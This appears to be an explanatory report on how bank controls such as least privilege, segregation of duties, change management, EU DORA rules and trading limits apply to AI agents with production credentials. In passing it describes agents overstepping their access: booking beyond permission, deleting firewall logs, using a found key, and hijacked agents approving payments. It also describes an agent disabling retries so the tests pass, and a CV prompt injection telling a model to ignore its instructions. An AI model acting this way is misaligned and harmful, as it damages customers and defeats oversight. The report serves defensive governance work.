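# Bank access control rules applied to AI agents with production credentials

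## How banks control access to live systems, and what changes when an AI agent holds the credentials

A bank keeps its accounts, payments and customer records on computer systems that its staff have to repair and update while customers are using them. Banks call these live systems production, to distinguish them from development systems, where programmers write software, and test systems, where they try it out. A mistake that would waste a few hours on a test system can send money to the wrong place in production, so banks limit who holds production credentials. These are the passwords, keys, tokens or certificates that let their holder read or change production systems.

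Banks developed these limits for employees, but companies now want AI agents to do some of employees' work. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as running code or changing files, without a person directing each step. An agent that releases software needs production credentials, so the bank has to work out how its staff rules apply to the agent.

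### Three controls and what they guard against

Privileged access allows actions ordinary users cannot take, such as changing settings, deleting data or granting rights to others. A system administrator with this access could empty a database and then erase the record of having done so. Banks restrict privileged access because insiders may abuse it and outsiders may steal it. They start with least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the rights its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them. An administrator has a second login, separate from the one for email and office work. Nobody may share it, and someone independent monitors its use. Just-in-time access is stricter, because the bank grants access for one task and withdraws it automatically when the task or a short period ends. Because people may keep their old rights when they change jobs, banks also carry out access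 recertification, a periodic check that every account still needs its rights.

Segregation of duties means that no single person or account can carry out a sensitive action from start to finish. Its classic purpose is to prevent fraud. A programmer who could both write and release a change to the payments software could add a line that moves a few pence from each transfer into his own account. If the bank splits the two jobs, he needs an accomplice. The split also catches honest mistakes, provided the second person actually reads the work. Where a bank cannot split a task, it usually has someone independent review the activity log afterwards.

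Change management is how staff request, test, approve, release and record changes to a system, and reverse them if necessary. It deals mostly with faults, such as an update that works on the programmer's machine but fails on the live servers, or a failed release that nobody knows how to undo. Staff therefore have to write down how they would reverse a change before they release it.

### Rules, guidance and examiners' questions

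The texts that describe these controls differ a good deal in legal force. Statutes and regulations are binding, and a bank that breaks one has broken the law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, states in its *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) that supervisory guidance lacks the force of law and that the agency takes no enforcement action over "non-compliance" with it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has put the same distinction into its own regulations, which it must follow, under the heading *Use of supervisory guidance*.

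Guidance still matters indirectly. It is one way regulators set out supervisory expectations, which are what they tell banks they will look for. OCC examiners may also criticise any specific practice that could damage a bank's safety and soundness. If a bank lets one programmer release untested payment code, an examiner can object to the danger without citing guidance. Guidance is often mildly worded. For example, Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, wrote in *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that institutions "can consider" the controls it listed for AI agents.

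An examiner's question has even less formal weight. The Federal Reserve sent its examiners a new booklet of the *FFIEC Information Technology Examination Handbook* (2024), a manual that US bank regulators share, with a note that it "does not impose new requirements". The booklet covers what examiners review when a bank develops or maintains software. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is also meant for examiners, as a framework for evaluating banks' use of "super intelligence" (SI), the OCC's term for artificial intelligence since late 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), told clients that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. Examiners' questions can still change what banks do. Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) reports that examiners now ask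 in routine examinations about kill switches, the means of shutting an AI system down at once. A bank that doesn't have one will probably build one after being asked.

### A patch to the payments service

In a hypothetical but ordinary failure, a bank's payments service sends a transfer to a clearing network, but the connection drops before the confirmation comes back. The service tries again, and the customer pays twice. A few lines of code can fix this by checking, before each retry, whether the network already has a payment with the same reference number.

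A support analyst who has noticed the double payments opens a ticket. She can read the service's production logs but cannot change anything. The manager who owns the payments service confirms the fault and authorises the work. A developer then writes the fix. His account lets him edit a working copy of the code and run it on a development system with made-up customers, but he cannot access production. The settings of the repository where the bank stores its code prevent him from approving his own change. A second developer, who has the right to accept changes into the main copy, reads the fix and accepts it.

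Next a tester installs the new version on the test system, the only place where she has installation rights. She cuts the connection mid-payment a few hundred times and checks that each payment goes out exactly once. Her results go to a change manager, who can approve a release but cannot change the code. He reads the ticket, the review, the test results and the plan for undoing the change, and makes sure no other team will be working on a connected system on the night of the release. He approves the release for Sunday between 2 and 4 a.m., when few payments are moving.

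On Sunday a release engineer requests and gets just-in-time access to production, which covers one service and expires after two hours. She starts the release tool, which logs in through a service account, an account used by software rather than a person. The tool checks that the package's checksum, a number computed from the file's contents, matches the one on the approval, then copies the package to the live servers. She can start or stop the release but cannot edit the package. Every command goes into a log that the security team reads and that neither she nor the developers can alter.

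An on-call operations engineer then watches the payments. If failures climb, he may restore the previous version (a rollback) without asking anyone, because the change manager approved that step along with the release. The rollback changes only the software, so if payments have gone out wrongly in the meantime, the bank has to ask for the money back.

Eight people have now handled a few lines of code. Only the operations engineer could change the live service on his own judgement, and all he can do is restore a version that has already been through the process.

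### The same patch with an AI agent

Now suppose the bank's procedures stay the same, but the developer gives the ticket to an AI agent and asks it to fix the fault and release the fix. The agent reads the ticket, writes the code and some tests, submits the change and, once the approvals are in, starts the release itself.

| Step | What happens to the old control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | The service owner still decides whether the work should happen. | Works |
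| Code | An account that reaches only the working copy confines an agent as it confines a person. An agent under the developer's login has all of the developer's rights. | Works with a separate account, otherwise only on paper |
| Review | The author may not approve the change. With the agent as author, the developer who instructed it may. | Only on paper |
| Test | The tester's trial is as good as before. Tests that the agent wrote for its own code are weaker evidence. | Works if the tester stays |
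| Approval | The change manager approves one package for one time slot. | Works while he has time to read the requests |
| Timed release | The time slot and the checksum still hold. The agent has taken over the release engineer's job as well as the developer's. | Timing works; the split of duties has no one to apply to |
| Log | Entries still arrive and nobody can alter them, but they may carry the developer's name. | Only on paper if the agent borrows a login |
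| Rollback | The operations engineer can still restore the previous version. | Works |

Checksums, time slots and account limits apply to anything that logs in, so they still work quite well when an AI agent holds the credentials. Controls that require two people can fail. At the review step, the repository records two names, the agent's and the developer's, so the software treats the requirement as met even though only one person was involved. Banks can easily fix this by requiring an approver other than the person who launched the agent. The problem also disappears if the agent uses the developer's login, because the repository then requires a second person, but the log no longer separates the agent's actions from the developer's.

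The bank has to restore a second party at the release step, either by keeping the release engineer or by giving the release to a different agent with different rights. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends separating agents by role and letting several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, with human approval also required for high-stakes ones. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, wrote the paper with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A release to a payments service is surely high-stakes, since OSFI names the autonomous deployment of defective code into production as a separate risk of agents.

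Some controls on the patch apply to the release engineer herself and don't appear on the ticket. She passed a background check, took training and signed an acceptable-use policy, and she can lose her job. When she moves to another department, the personnel office notifies the access management staff, who remove her rights. An agent does not resign or transfer, so the personnel office never sends that notice. The bank can apply these measures only to a person it has made answerable for the agent. ASD says more generally that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents.

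### Three ways an agent gets its credentials

Suppose the release goes badly, and an investigator finds a log entry showing that somebody altered the payments database at 3.12 on Sunday morning. How much she can learn from the entry depends on how the agent got its credentials.

The agent may have its own identity. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that each agent should have unique identifiers, credentials and rights, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. The investigator can then identify both the agent and the developer it was working for, and the bank can cut off that agent without interrupting the developer's work. ASD also calls for a register of agents, with no access for any agent missing from it. Much of the technology already exists, but the guidance is unfinished.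 NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, proposed a project on the subject in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) and is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

The agent may instead use the rights of the person who launched it, as when a developer runs an agent on a laptop under their own account. This is convenient and, according to NIST, common. The log then records the agent's actions under the developer's name. If the developer denies altering the database and blames the agent, the log cannot show whether that is true. The bank therefore loses non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever carried out an action cannot plausibly deny it later. The agent also gains access to everything the developer can reach, most of which the patch does not require.

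The worst case for the investigator is a shared or found key. Many services accept a fixed key, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that such a key does not prove identity and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Several agents may share one, or an agent may find one while looking for a way past an obstacle. The log entry then shows only that someone had the key. If the key belongs to a forgotten service account, the entry may even list a system that had nothing to do with the patch. Recertification helps little here because it checks the rights a bank has granted, and nobody granted these to the agent.

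A separate identity is clearly the best of the three for accountability, but the log still doesn't fully show what happened. ASD describes an invented procurement agent with wide access to financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's rights to approve payments. The log correctly names the agent for every action, so the entries look legitimate, which delays detection. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with many rights that acts on behalf of someone with few. Another of ASD's examples is close to the payments patch. An insider asks an update agent to apply a security patch to all devices and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, since its permissions allow the deletion even though the request came from outside the privileged IT staff.

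### How agents differ from scripts and service accounts

Software has held production credentials for decades, as the release tool in the example does through its service account. Many of the controls banks apply to service accounts also suit agents, including named owners, narrow rights and short-lived keys. But unlike an agent, a conventional script carries out steps that a programmer wrote beforehand, so a reviewer can read them and the bank can grant exactly the rights they require.

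An agent chooses its steps as it goes. NIST warns that agents can try several paths to a goal and use unexpected tools or data on the way, and ASD warns that the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. A successful test is therefore weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for a script. In August, ASD (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. It made bookings beyond the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. In the payments example, an agent told to stop double payments could switch off retries. Every test for duplicates would pass, but a payment interrupted by a dropped connection would never arrive.

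Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that an AI model will process so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. David C explains that this is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which an intruder types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by making the database treat whatever arrives through the form as data. A language model can't separate instructions from data this way, because it receives both as one stretch of text and predicts what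 comes next, whoever wrote each part. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Filters and training lower the odds of a successful attack, but he thinks it may never be possible to rule one out, so he advises limiting the damage with safeguards outside the model. One simple safeguard, which he takes from an online discussion, is to give a model reading a person's text no more rights than that person has.

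The agent working on the payments patch has the right to release code, and it also reads the ticket, which may well contain a customer's complaint pasted in by the support analyst. A human developer would not mistake that complaint for a manager's order, but the agent might. On David C's principle, the agent that reads the ticket should not have release rights at all. The bank would then be segregating duties for a new reason, to separate the work exposed to strangers' text from the work that can do harm.

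Agents are also fast. The change manager in the example sees perhaps a dozen requests a night and can read them, but an agent, or twenty of them, can produce more than he could get through in a week. Banks and supervisors distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. Speed weakens the second kind of oversight most. ASD notes that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, so the watcher may see a deletion only after it is complete. Requiring approval in advance does hold the agent back, but it tires the approver. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this to a known method of breaking into accounts, in which attackers send login prompts to someone's phone until he taps "approve" to make them stop. People who get constant requests from an agent learn to click "allow" in the same way, and the record of approvals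 is then very weak evidence that anyone reviewed the requests.

The proposed remedy is to ask for approval less often and choose the occasions carefully. ASD wants the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and it reserves checkpoints for actions where a mistake would be serious, such as deleting critical records. The OCC (2026) examiner framework similarly says that controls could grow stricter as the consequences of failure grow. It adds that a simple agent with authority to initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By that measure, the most important right in the payments patch is the right to release it. A bank that lets an agent write the code but keeps the release engineer has given up much less control than one that hands over both tasks.

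## Knight Capital and the rules for trading algorithms

Securities firms put software in charge of live orders long before AI agents existed. A trading algorithm decides when to send an order to an exchange, at what price and for how many shares, and it works too fast for anyone to approve each order. In August 2012, software of this kind failed badly at Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. The failure began with a software release similar to the payments patch. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

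### The server the technician missed

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old SMARS feature called Power Peg kept a running count of the shares traded so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its production servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg were switched on again, it would now keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

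In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old feature, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began copying the code to its eight SMARS servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one server. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

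At about 8.01 am on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

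Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders carrying the flag kept arriving, so those servers started to run Power Peg as well. In the payments example, the operations engineer may restore the previous version without asking anyone. That is sensible only while the previous version still handles the incoming data correctly, which was no longer the case at Knight.

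The SEC concluded that a written procedure for a "simple double-check" of the release could have averted the episode. This is probably right, since the reviewer would only have had to compare eight servers. But a double-check guards against only one kind of mistake, and Knight also lacked controls that would have worked whatever the cause. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that cut off the router would have taken effect almost at once.

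Knight had checks for erroneous orders in its customer interface and its order management system, but both came before the router, where the fault was.

### What regulators require of firms whose software trades

Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires a broker to have controls designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders with an abnormal price or size and orders that look like duplicates. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use its trading systems. The financial limits must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control",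 and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

Knight's staff had assessed the firm against this rule and concluded that it complied. They had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified in writing that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the SEC did not accept this as certifying that the controls themselves complied. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

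The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), later numbered 2017/589, sets more detailed rules for how firms release and change their trading algorithms. A firm must test its algorithms in an environment separate from production. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update, and a designated person must review any material change to production before it is made, in more depth for larger changes. The firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. If an AI agent wrote the code, the firm would have to decide which person to record as having made the change.

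The standard also requires "controlled deployment". Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the number of venues it uses, its trading volume and its positions. Knight, by contrast, installed its code in stages over several days but apparently sent it no live orders of the new kind until the programme opened, so its exposure did not increase in stages.

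Once the algorithm is trading, further limits apply to every order:

- Price collars block orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum values and volumes block orders that are unusually large.
- Message limits stop the firm from flooding an exchange with orders or cancellations.
- Throttles disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

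Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. To do this, they must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A kill function cannot reverse a completed trade, so at Knight it would have stopped the unwanted trading but left the firm holding whatever it had already bought.

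The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market supervisors, has since explained how it reads these requirements. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is not binding, but it is more specific than the regulation. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader and let the order through if the trader insists. It also asks firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, to catch loops like the one Knight's router was in.

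### How a limit differs from an approval

Suppose a customer orders 10,000 shares, and a faulty router keeps sending child orders for 100 shares each. A person who has to approve every child order would see a 101st request that looks just like the first, but is wrong because the first 100 already cover the customer's order. She would have to keep count herself to catch the error, and Knight averaged almost 1,500 trades a second.

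A hard limit handles the same fault differently:

1. Before trading starts, risk staff set a maximum, here 10,000 shares for this customer's order.
2. Engineers put the check at the last point before the exchange, where every order has to pass, and give the router no right to change the figure.
3. The check adds each new order to the running total. It lets through the first hundred and rejects the 101st.
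4. If the router keeps trying, a throttle switches the strategy off, and only a designated person can switch it back on.
5. Anyone who wants a higher maximum has to ask risk management.

People still use their judgement to set the numerical limit, but they do so in advance, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The check doesn't depend on anyone understanding the fault, so it works as well against forgotten code as against new code. However, it doesn't catch errors below the limit, such as a router buying 5,000 shares of the wrong company.

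Regulators require limits even when a person approves the orders. Some firms have a trader authorise orders before they go out, but ESMA still considers this algorithmic trading because the algorithm has determined the price, timing or size.

The rules are stricter about who controls a check than about where it runs. Under the EU standard, a firm that lets clients trade through its connection must be the only one able to set or change those clients' limits. For a firm's own algorithms, ESMA recommends writing hard limits into the algorithm's code where possible. That is reasonable for a conventional program, which does not edit itself, but a bad idea for an AI agent that can change files. A bank should keep the agent's limits somewhere the agent has no write access.

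### Whether the limits have worked

The public record overrepresents failures, because regulators have little reason to publish cases in which a limit blocked a bad order. ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. They found that most firms had built limits into their trading, but their practices were "not always robust".

The most informative case is an error at Citigroup's London trading arm on 2 May 2022, because one order met both hard and soft blocks. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The system displayed 711 warnings in one window that showed only the first 18 lines. Of these warnings, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice*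 (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, and the trader overrode the rest.

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls in the trading system blocked or suspended most of what was left, but an algorithm that spread sales over the day sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, 14 minutes after placing it. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million in total. The London desk had no hard block on the total size of a basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. Such a block would have stopped the whole order.

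The limits that nobody could override blocked more than half of the absurd order, but the warnings that a person could dismiss blocked none of it. One monitoring team failed to escalate 284 alerts, and another sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

Hard limits can also be useless if a firm sets them too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a Merrill Lynch limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day. The firm caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 and paid $12.5 million.

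After a software change at Goldman Sachs in August 2013, a configuration error sent about 16,000 options orders to exchanges at a price of $1 each. The firm had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing orders when messages went out too fast, and they worked until an employee lifted several of them (SEC, 2015). According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), he did so because he believed he had the authority and because no one objected. Goldman paid $7 million to settle the SEC's charges.

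Overrides of soft blocks remain a problem. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports that until July 2025 TD Securities had no adequate system for reviewing its traders' overrides.

### An agent with a command line

Trading limits work because every order has a price and a quantity, so a simple program can add orders up and compare the total with a maximum. Every order also has to leave through the firm's connection to the exchange, which is an obvious place to put the check.

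The commands an AI agent types on a command line have no common unit in which they can be added up. The command that deletes a temporary file may differ by a single word from the one that deletes a customer database, and one harmless-looking line can start a script that makes ten thousand changes. The agent may also have other routes to the same data, such as a web interface or a key it has found. A check on the command line alone would miss actions taken through those routes, just as Knight's checks in front of its router missed the orders the router itself generated.

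Limits are better placed in the systems the agent acts on, where they apply whichever route it takes. This works well when the actions can be counted. A payments system can cap how much an agent's account sends in an hour. A database can refuse to delete more than a hundred records at a time, but it also needs to keep a running total, because an agent could split a large deletion into smaller ones, just as a trader could split a blocked order. A release tool can restrict a new version to one server until a person has looked at the results, which comes close to the EU's controlled deployment.

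A limit on the number of changes doesn't prevent single actions with large effects. If the agent in the payments example switches off retries or grants administrator rights to another account, it has made only one change, which any sensible limit would allow. For actions like these, the bank has to apply least privilege and withhold the right altogether, or require approval.

The kill function only partly applies to AI agents. A bank can revoke an agent's credentials and stop its running processes, which is easiest if the agent has its own identity, but it also has to find any scheduled jobs the agent has left behind. Exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's mistaken trades under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. Most computer systems have no such remedy, so a bank whose agent has deleted a database depends on its backups.

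Trading firms have already had to fit AI into these rules. ESMA reports that some market participants use neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human intervention. It wants firms to account for the risks of these signals when they set their limits, and to consider testing again after changes such as retraining a model. The limits still work because the model's recommendations can only be carried out as orders with a price and a quantity. A bank could treat its agents the same way by removing their access to the command line and letting them act only through narrow tools that accept a few countable requests. This would make the agents much less useful, since they could no longer improvise a repair that nobody had built a tool for.

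## The European Union's DORA rules, read clause by clause for an AI agent

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation 2022/2554) covers every computer system that a bank in the European Union relies on, whereas the EU's trading standard covers one kind of software. DORA also binds insurers, payment firms, exchanges and most other financial companies. EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of legislation, lists it as in force.

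DORA is fairly general about access to live systems. A bank must limit access to what "legitimate and approved functions and activities" require, and it must record, test, assess, approve and verify every change. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), a European Commission technical standard, gives the detailed requirements. Both texts are legally binding, although a small bank with simple systems may do less than a large one.

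The clauses on access and changes don't mention AI, so how they apply to an agent depends on general terms. DORA calls any software or hardware in a firm's systems an "ICT (information and communication technology) asset", and an agent is software. BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), non-binding guidance from Germany's financial supervisor, also treats AI systems as ICT assets and counts the model itself as software. The bank must therefore list the agent in its asset records, with a unique identifier, an owner, the business functions it supports, its links to other systems and whether it can reach the internet. But an agent also logs in and changes things, as an employee does, and the standard's most precise identity rule is about employees.

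The bank itself bears every duty in the table. The third column shows whose access, or what work, each duty concerns.

| Provision of the standard | What the bank must do | What it covers | How an agent can comply | Where the wording runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (Art. 20) | Identify everyone and everything with access; one account per staff member | People and systems, but the one-account rule covers only staff | Its own identity, tied to an owner | Whether each running copy needs an identity |
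| Shared accounts (Art. 21(c)) | Keep them to a minimum; be able to identify users at all times | "Users" | No shared keys | "User" has no definition |
| Access rights (Art. 21(a), (b)) | Apply least privilege; avoid combinations of rights that defeat controls | Rights, whoever holds them | Narrow rights for each task | Tasks whose steps nobody knows beforehand |
| Reviews (Art. 21(e)) | Withdraw unneeded rights promptly; update the rest every 12 months, or every 6 for critical systems | Accounts and their rights | Automatic expiry | The rules that create short-lived accounts |
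| Logging (Art. 12) | Record access, changes and operations; protect the records | Events | Entries under its own identity | The agent's instructions and what it read |
| Changes (Art. 17) | Keep approval independent of requesting and implementing | "Functions" | Approval by someone who did not launch it | Whether software can approve |
| Emergency changes (Art. 17) | Have safeguards; assess and approve afterwards | Urgent changes | A person declares the emergency | Who may declare one |
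| Development and testing (Arts. 8, 16) | Separate them from production; review and test code | Environments and code | Work on a development system with disguised data | How to test an agent that varies between runs |

### Identity rules written for staff

Article 20 requires a bank to uniquely identify the "natural persons and systems" that access its information. It adds a stricter rule for people, which is that every member of staff at the bank or a technology supplier must have a unique identity that corresponds to a unique account. An agent is a system but not a member of staff, so only the first rule applies to it.

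This matters when a bank runs many agents. Suppose twenty copies of a coding agent are working on twenty tickets, one of which is the payments patch. The bank could give them all a single service account and argue that it has uniquely identified "the coding agent" as one system, an argument it could not make for twenty developers. If something then went wrong in the payments code, an investigator would know that a coding agent was responsible, but not which copy or who had launched it.

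If a developer runs an agent under his own login, the better reading of Article 20 is probably that the agent is a separate system and needs its own identity. Unlike a text editor, an agent can decide for itself to open the payments database. In the standard's preamble, the European Commission warns that malicious users can obstruct investigations if firms cannot say who is accountable for actions taken through a shared account, and a borrowed login creates the same problem. Still, Article 20 does not define where one system ends and another begins, so a bank could argue that the agent is only a tool and that the developer is the one accessing the system.

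The rule on records has a smaller gap. A bank must keep a record of all identity assignments, even after a reorganisation or the end of a contract, but the standard attaches this duty to the staff rule. For agents, the bank has only a general duty to manage the creation, change and termination of "all accounts". It could delete an agent's account after its task, as it should, but keep no record of which agent had held it, which an investigator would need a month later.

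Article 21 is more helpful against shared keys. It requires banks to limit shared and generic accounts "to the extent possible" and to ensure that users are identifiable for their actions at all times. DORA defines 65 terms but not "user", so the bank must be able to trace an agent's actions to either the developer or the agent, depending on which one counts as the user. A key shared by several agents fails on either reading, as does a key that an agent has found in a configuration file. Banks may still allow shared accounts in exceptional cases, provided they preserve accountability. For example, a bank could keep the shared password in a digital vault that releases it to one identified agent at a time and records when.

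The rule covering laptops, where many developers run their agents, also focuses on staff. Banks must install security mechanisms on portable devices and ensure that neither staff nor suppliers can remove or bypass those mechanisms without authorisation. The clause does not mention software acting on a staff member's behalf, but a bank would be unwise to treat agents as exempt, because an agent with a developer's rights can switch off whatever the developer can.

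### Least privilege for a task nobody has mapped

Article 21 bases access on need-to-know, need-to-use and least privilege. Need-to-know limits what the holder may see, and need-to-use limits which systems the holder may operate. These principles concern the rights themselves, so they apply to an agent as written. For the payments patch, an agent needs the ticket, a working copy of the code and the development system, but not the live database.

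The bank has to set the agent's rights before the agent has worked out what the task involves. While tracing the double payments, the agent may have a good reason, which nobody foresaw, to read the settings of the connection to the clearing network. Granting wide rights in case they prove useful gives up least privilege, but making the agent ask each time wears out the person who answers. A sensible compromise is to let the agent read widely on the development system and strictly limit what it may change anywhere else.

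The same article requires segregation of duties to prevent "combinations of access rights that may be used to circumvent controls". This is the standard's most useful phrase for agents because it does not depend on two people being involved. An account that can both write and release the payments code has such a combination, whether a person or an agent uses it.

The phrase is harder to apply if the developer launches two agents, one with the right to write code and the other with the right to release it. Each account looks harmless when access software checks it alone, but the developer can use both. To apply the clause properly, a bank would check the combined rights of all the agents one person can instruct, which it could do only if it had recorded who launched each agent.

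Banks must grant privileged access on a need-to-use or ad hoc basis, and must use dedicated accounts for administrative tasks where possible. Just-in-time access meets the first requirement well. Privileged access also requires "strong authentication", which for employees often means a password and a code from a phone. If a developer supplies that code for an agent, it authenticates only the developer. The clause refers to leading practices without prescribing a method, so a bank can use short-lived certificates that prove which agent is connecting. The bank will have to judge what counts as leading practice, since NIST's work on agent identity is unfinished.

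### Six-monthly reviews and agents that live for minutes

Under Article 21, a bank must update access rights whenever changes are necessary, and at least once a year. For systems that support critical or important functions, it must do so at least every six months. Under DORA, a function is critical or important if its disruption would materially impair a firm's finances, services or legal compliance, so the payments service almost certainly qualifies.

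These intervals suit employees, who may hold the same job for years. An agent that works on a ticket for twenty minutes could complete more than 13,000 runs, back to back, between two six-monthly reviews. If the bank creates an account for each run and deletes it afterwards, a reviewer who opens the list of accounts on 30 June sees none of them. The bank would comply with the required interval without having reviewed any of those accounts.

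The article's rule on withdrawing access suits short-lived agents much better. Banks must withdraw rights "without undue delay" when employment ends or when the access is no longer necessary. An agent isn't employed, but its access becomes unnecessary when its task is finished. Rights that expire automatically meet this requirement more reliably than a personnel office could.

The bank can still review the rule that grants the rights. Suppose a bank gives any agent with a payments ticket write access to the payments code for two hours. If that rule is too broad, every agent gets too much access, and expiry only limits how long each one has it. The standard requires updates to access rights but does not mention the rules that grant them. The natural way to carry out its purpose would be to review each rule at least every six months, together with a sample of logs showing which rights the agents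 used. The bank can probably remove rights that no agent has used in six months.

Long-lived agent accounts have the opposite problem, because the agent may change while its rights stay the same. BaFin points out that outside suppliers sometimes change their AI models without announcement, which makes testing harder. It also makes access reviews harder. A manager who confirmed in January that an agent needed certain rights was relying on how it behaved then. If the supplier replaces the model in February, a bank that reviews access only on schedule will not check again until July. It would do better to review the agent's rights immediately when the model changes, much as it would when an employee changes jobs.

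### Logs that record actions but not reasons

A bank must log access, identity management, changes and system operations, and it must protect the logs against tampering and deletion. It must also detect failures of the logging system and synchronise its computers' clocks. With synchronised clocks, the bank can put the actions of several fast agents in order.

DORA requires banks to protect logs against anything that might alter them. In an example from ASD, an update agent deletes firewall logs at an insider's request. A bank in that position would have to explain why the agent's account could delete the logs at all.

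The standard leaves the level of detail to the bank, as long as the logs are good enough to detect unusual activity. A record of actions is usually enough for a script, but explaining an agent's actions also requires its instructions, the model version and whatever it read, such as a hidden instruction in the payments ticket. BaFin recommends that banks, depending on the risk, keep complete records of AI decisions and model versions. It also lists logging relevant outputs and calls between systems among the measures that have proved useful. An agent's instructions and the documents it opened belong in the same record, though they may contain customer data and so need protection.

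An agent's mistake can also become a reportable incident. DORA's definition of an ICT-related incident covers events "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromise the security of its systems and harm its data or services. The definition does not require malice. If an agent deletes a payments table because it has concluded that the table is redundant, the bank still did not plan the deletion. BaFin confirms that the duty to report major incidents can extend to AI systems and suggests labelling such cases.

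### An independent function approves the change

Article 17 applies to all changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters. The functions that approve changes must be independent of those that request and implement them. In the payments patch, the developer who launched the agent cannot approve the change, because he requested it. To enforce this, the bank still has to configure the repository to identify who launched the agent.

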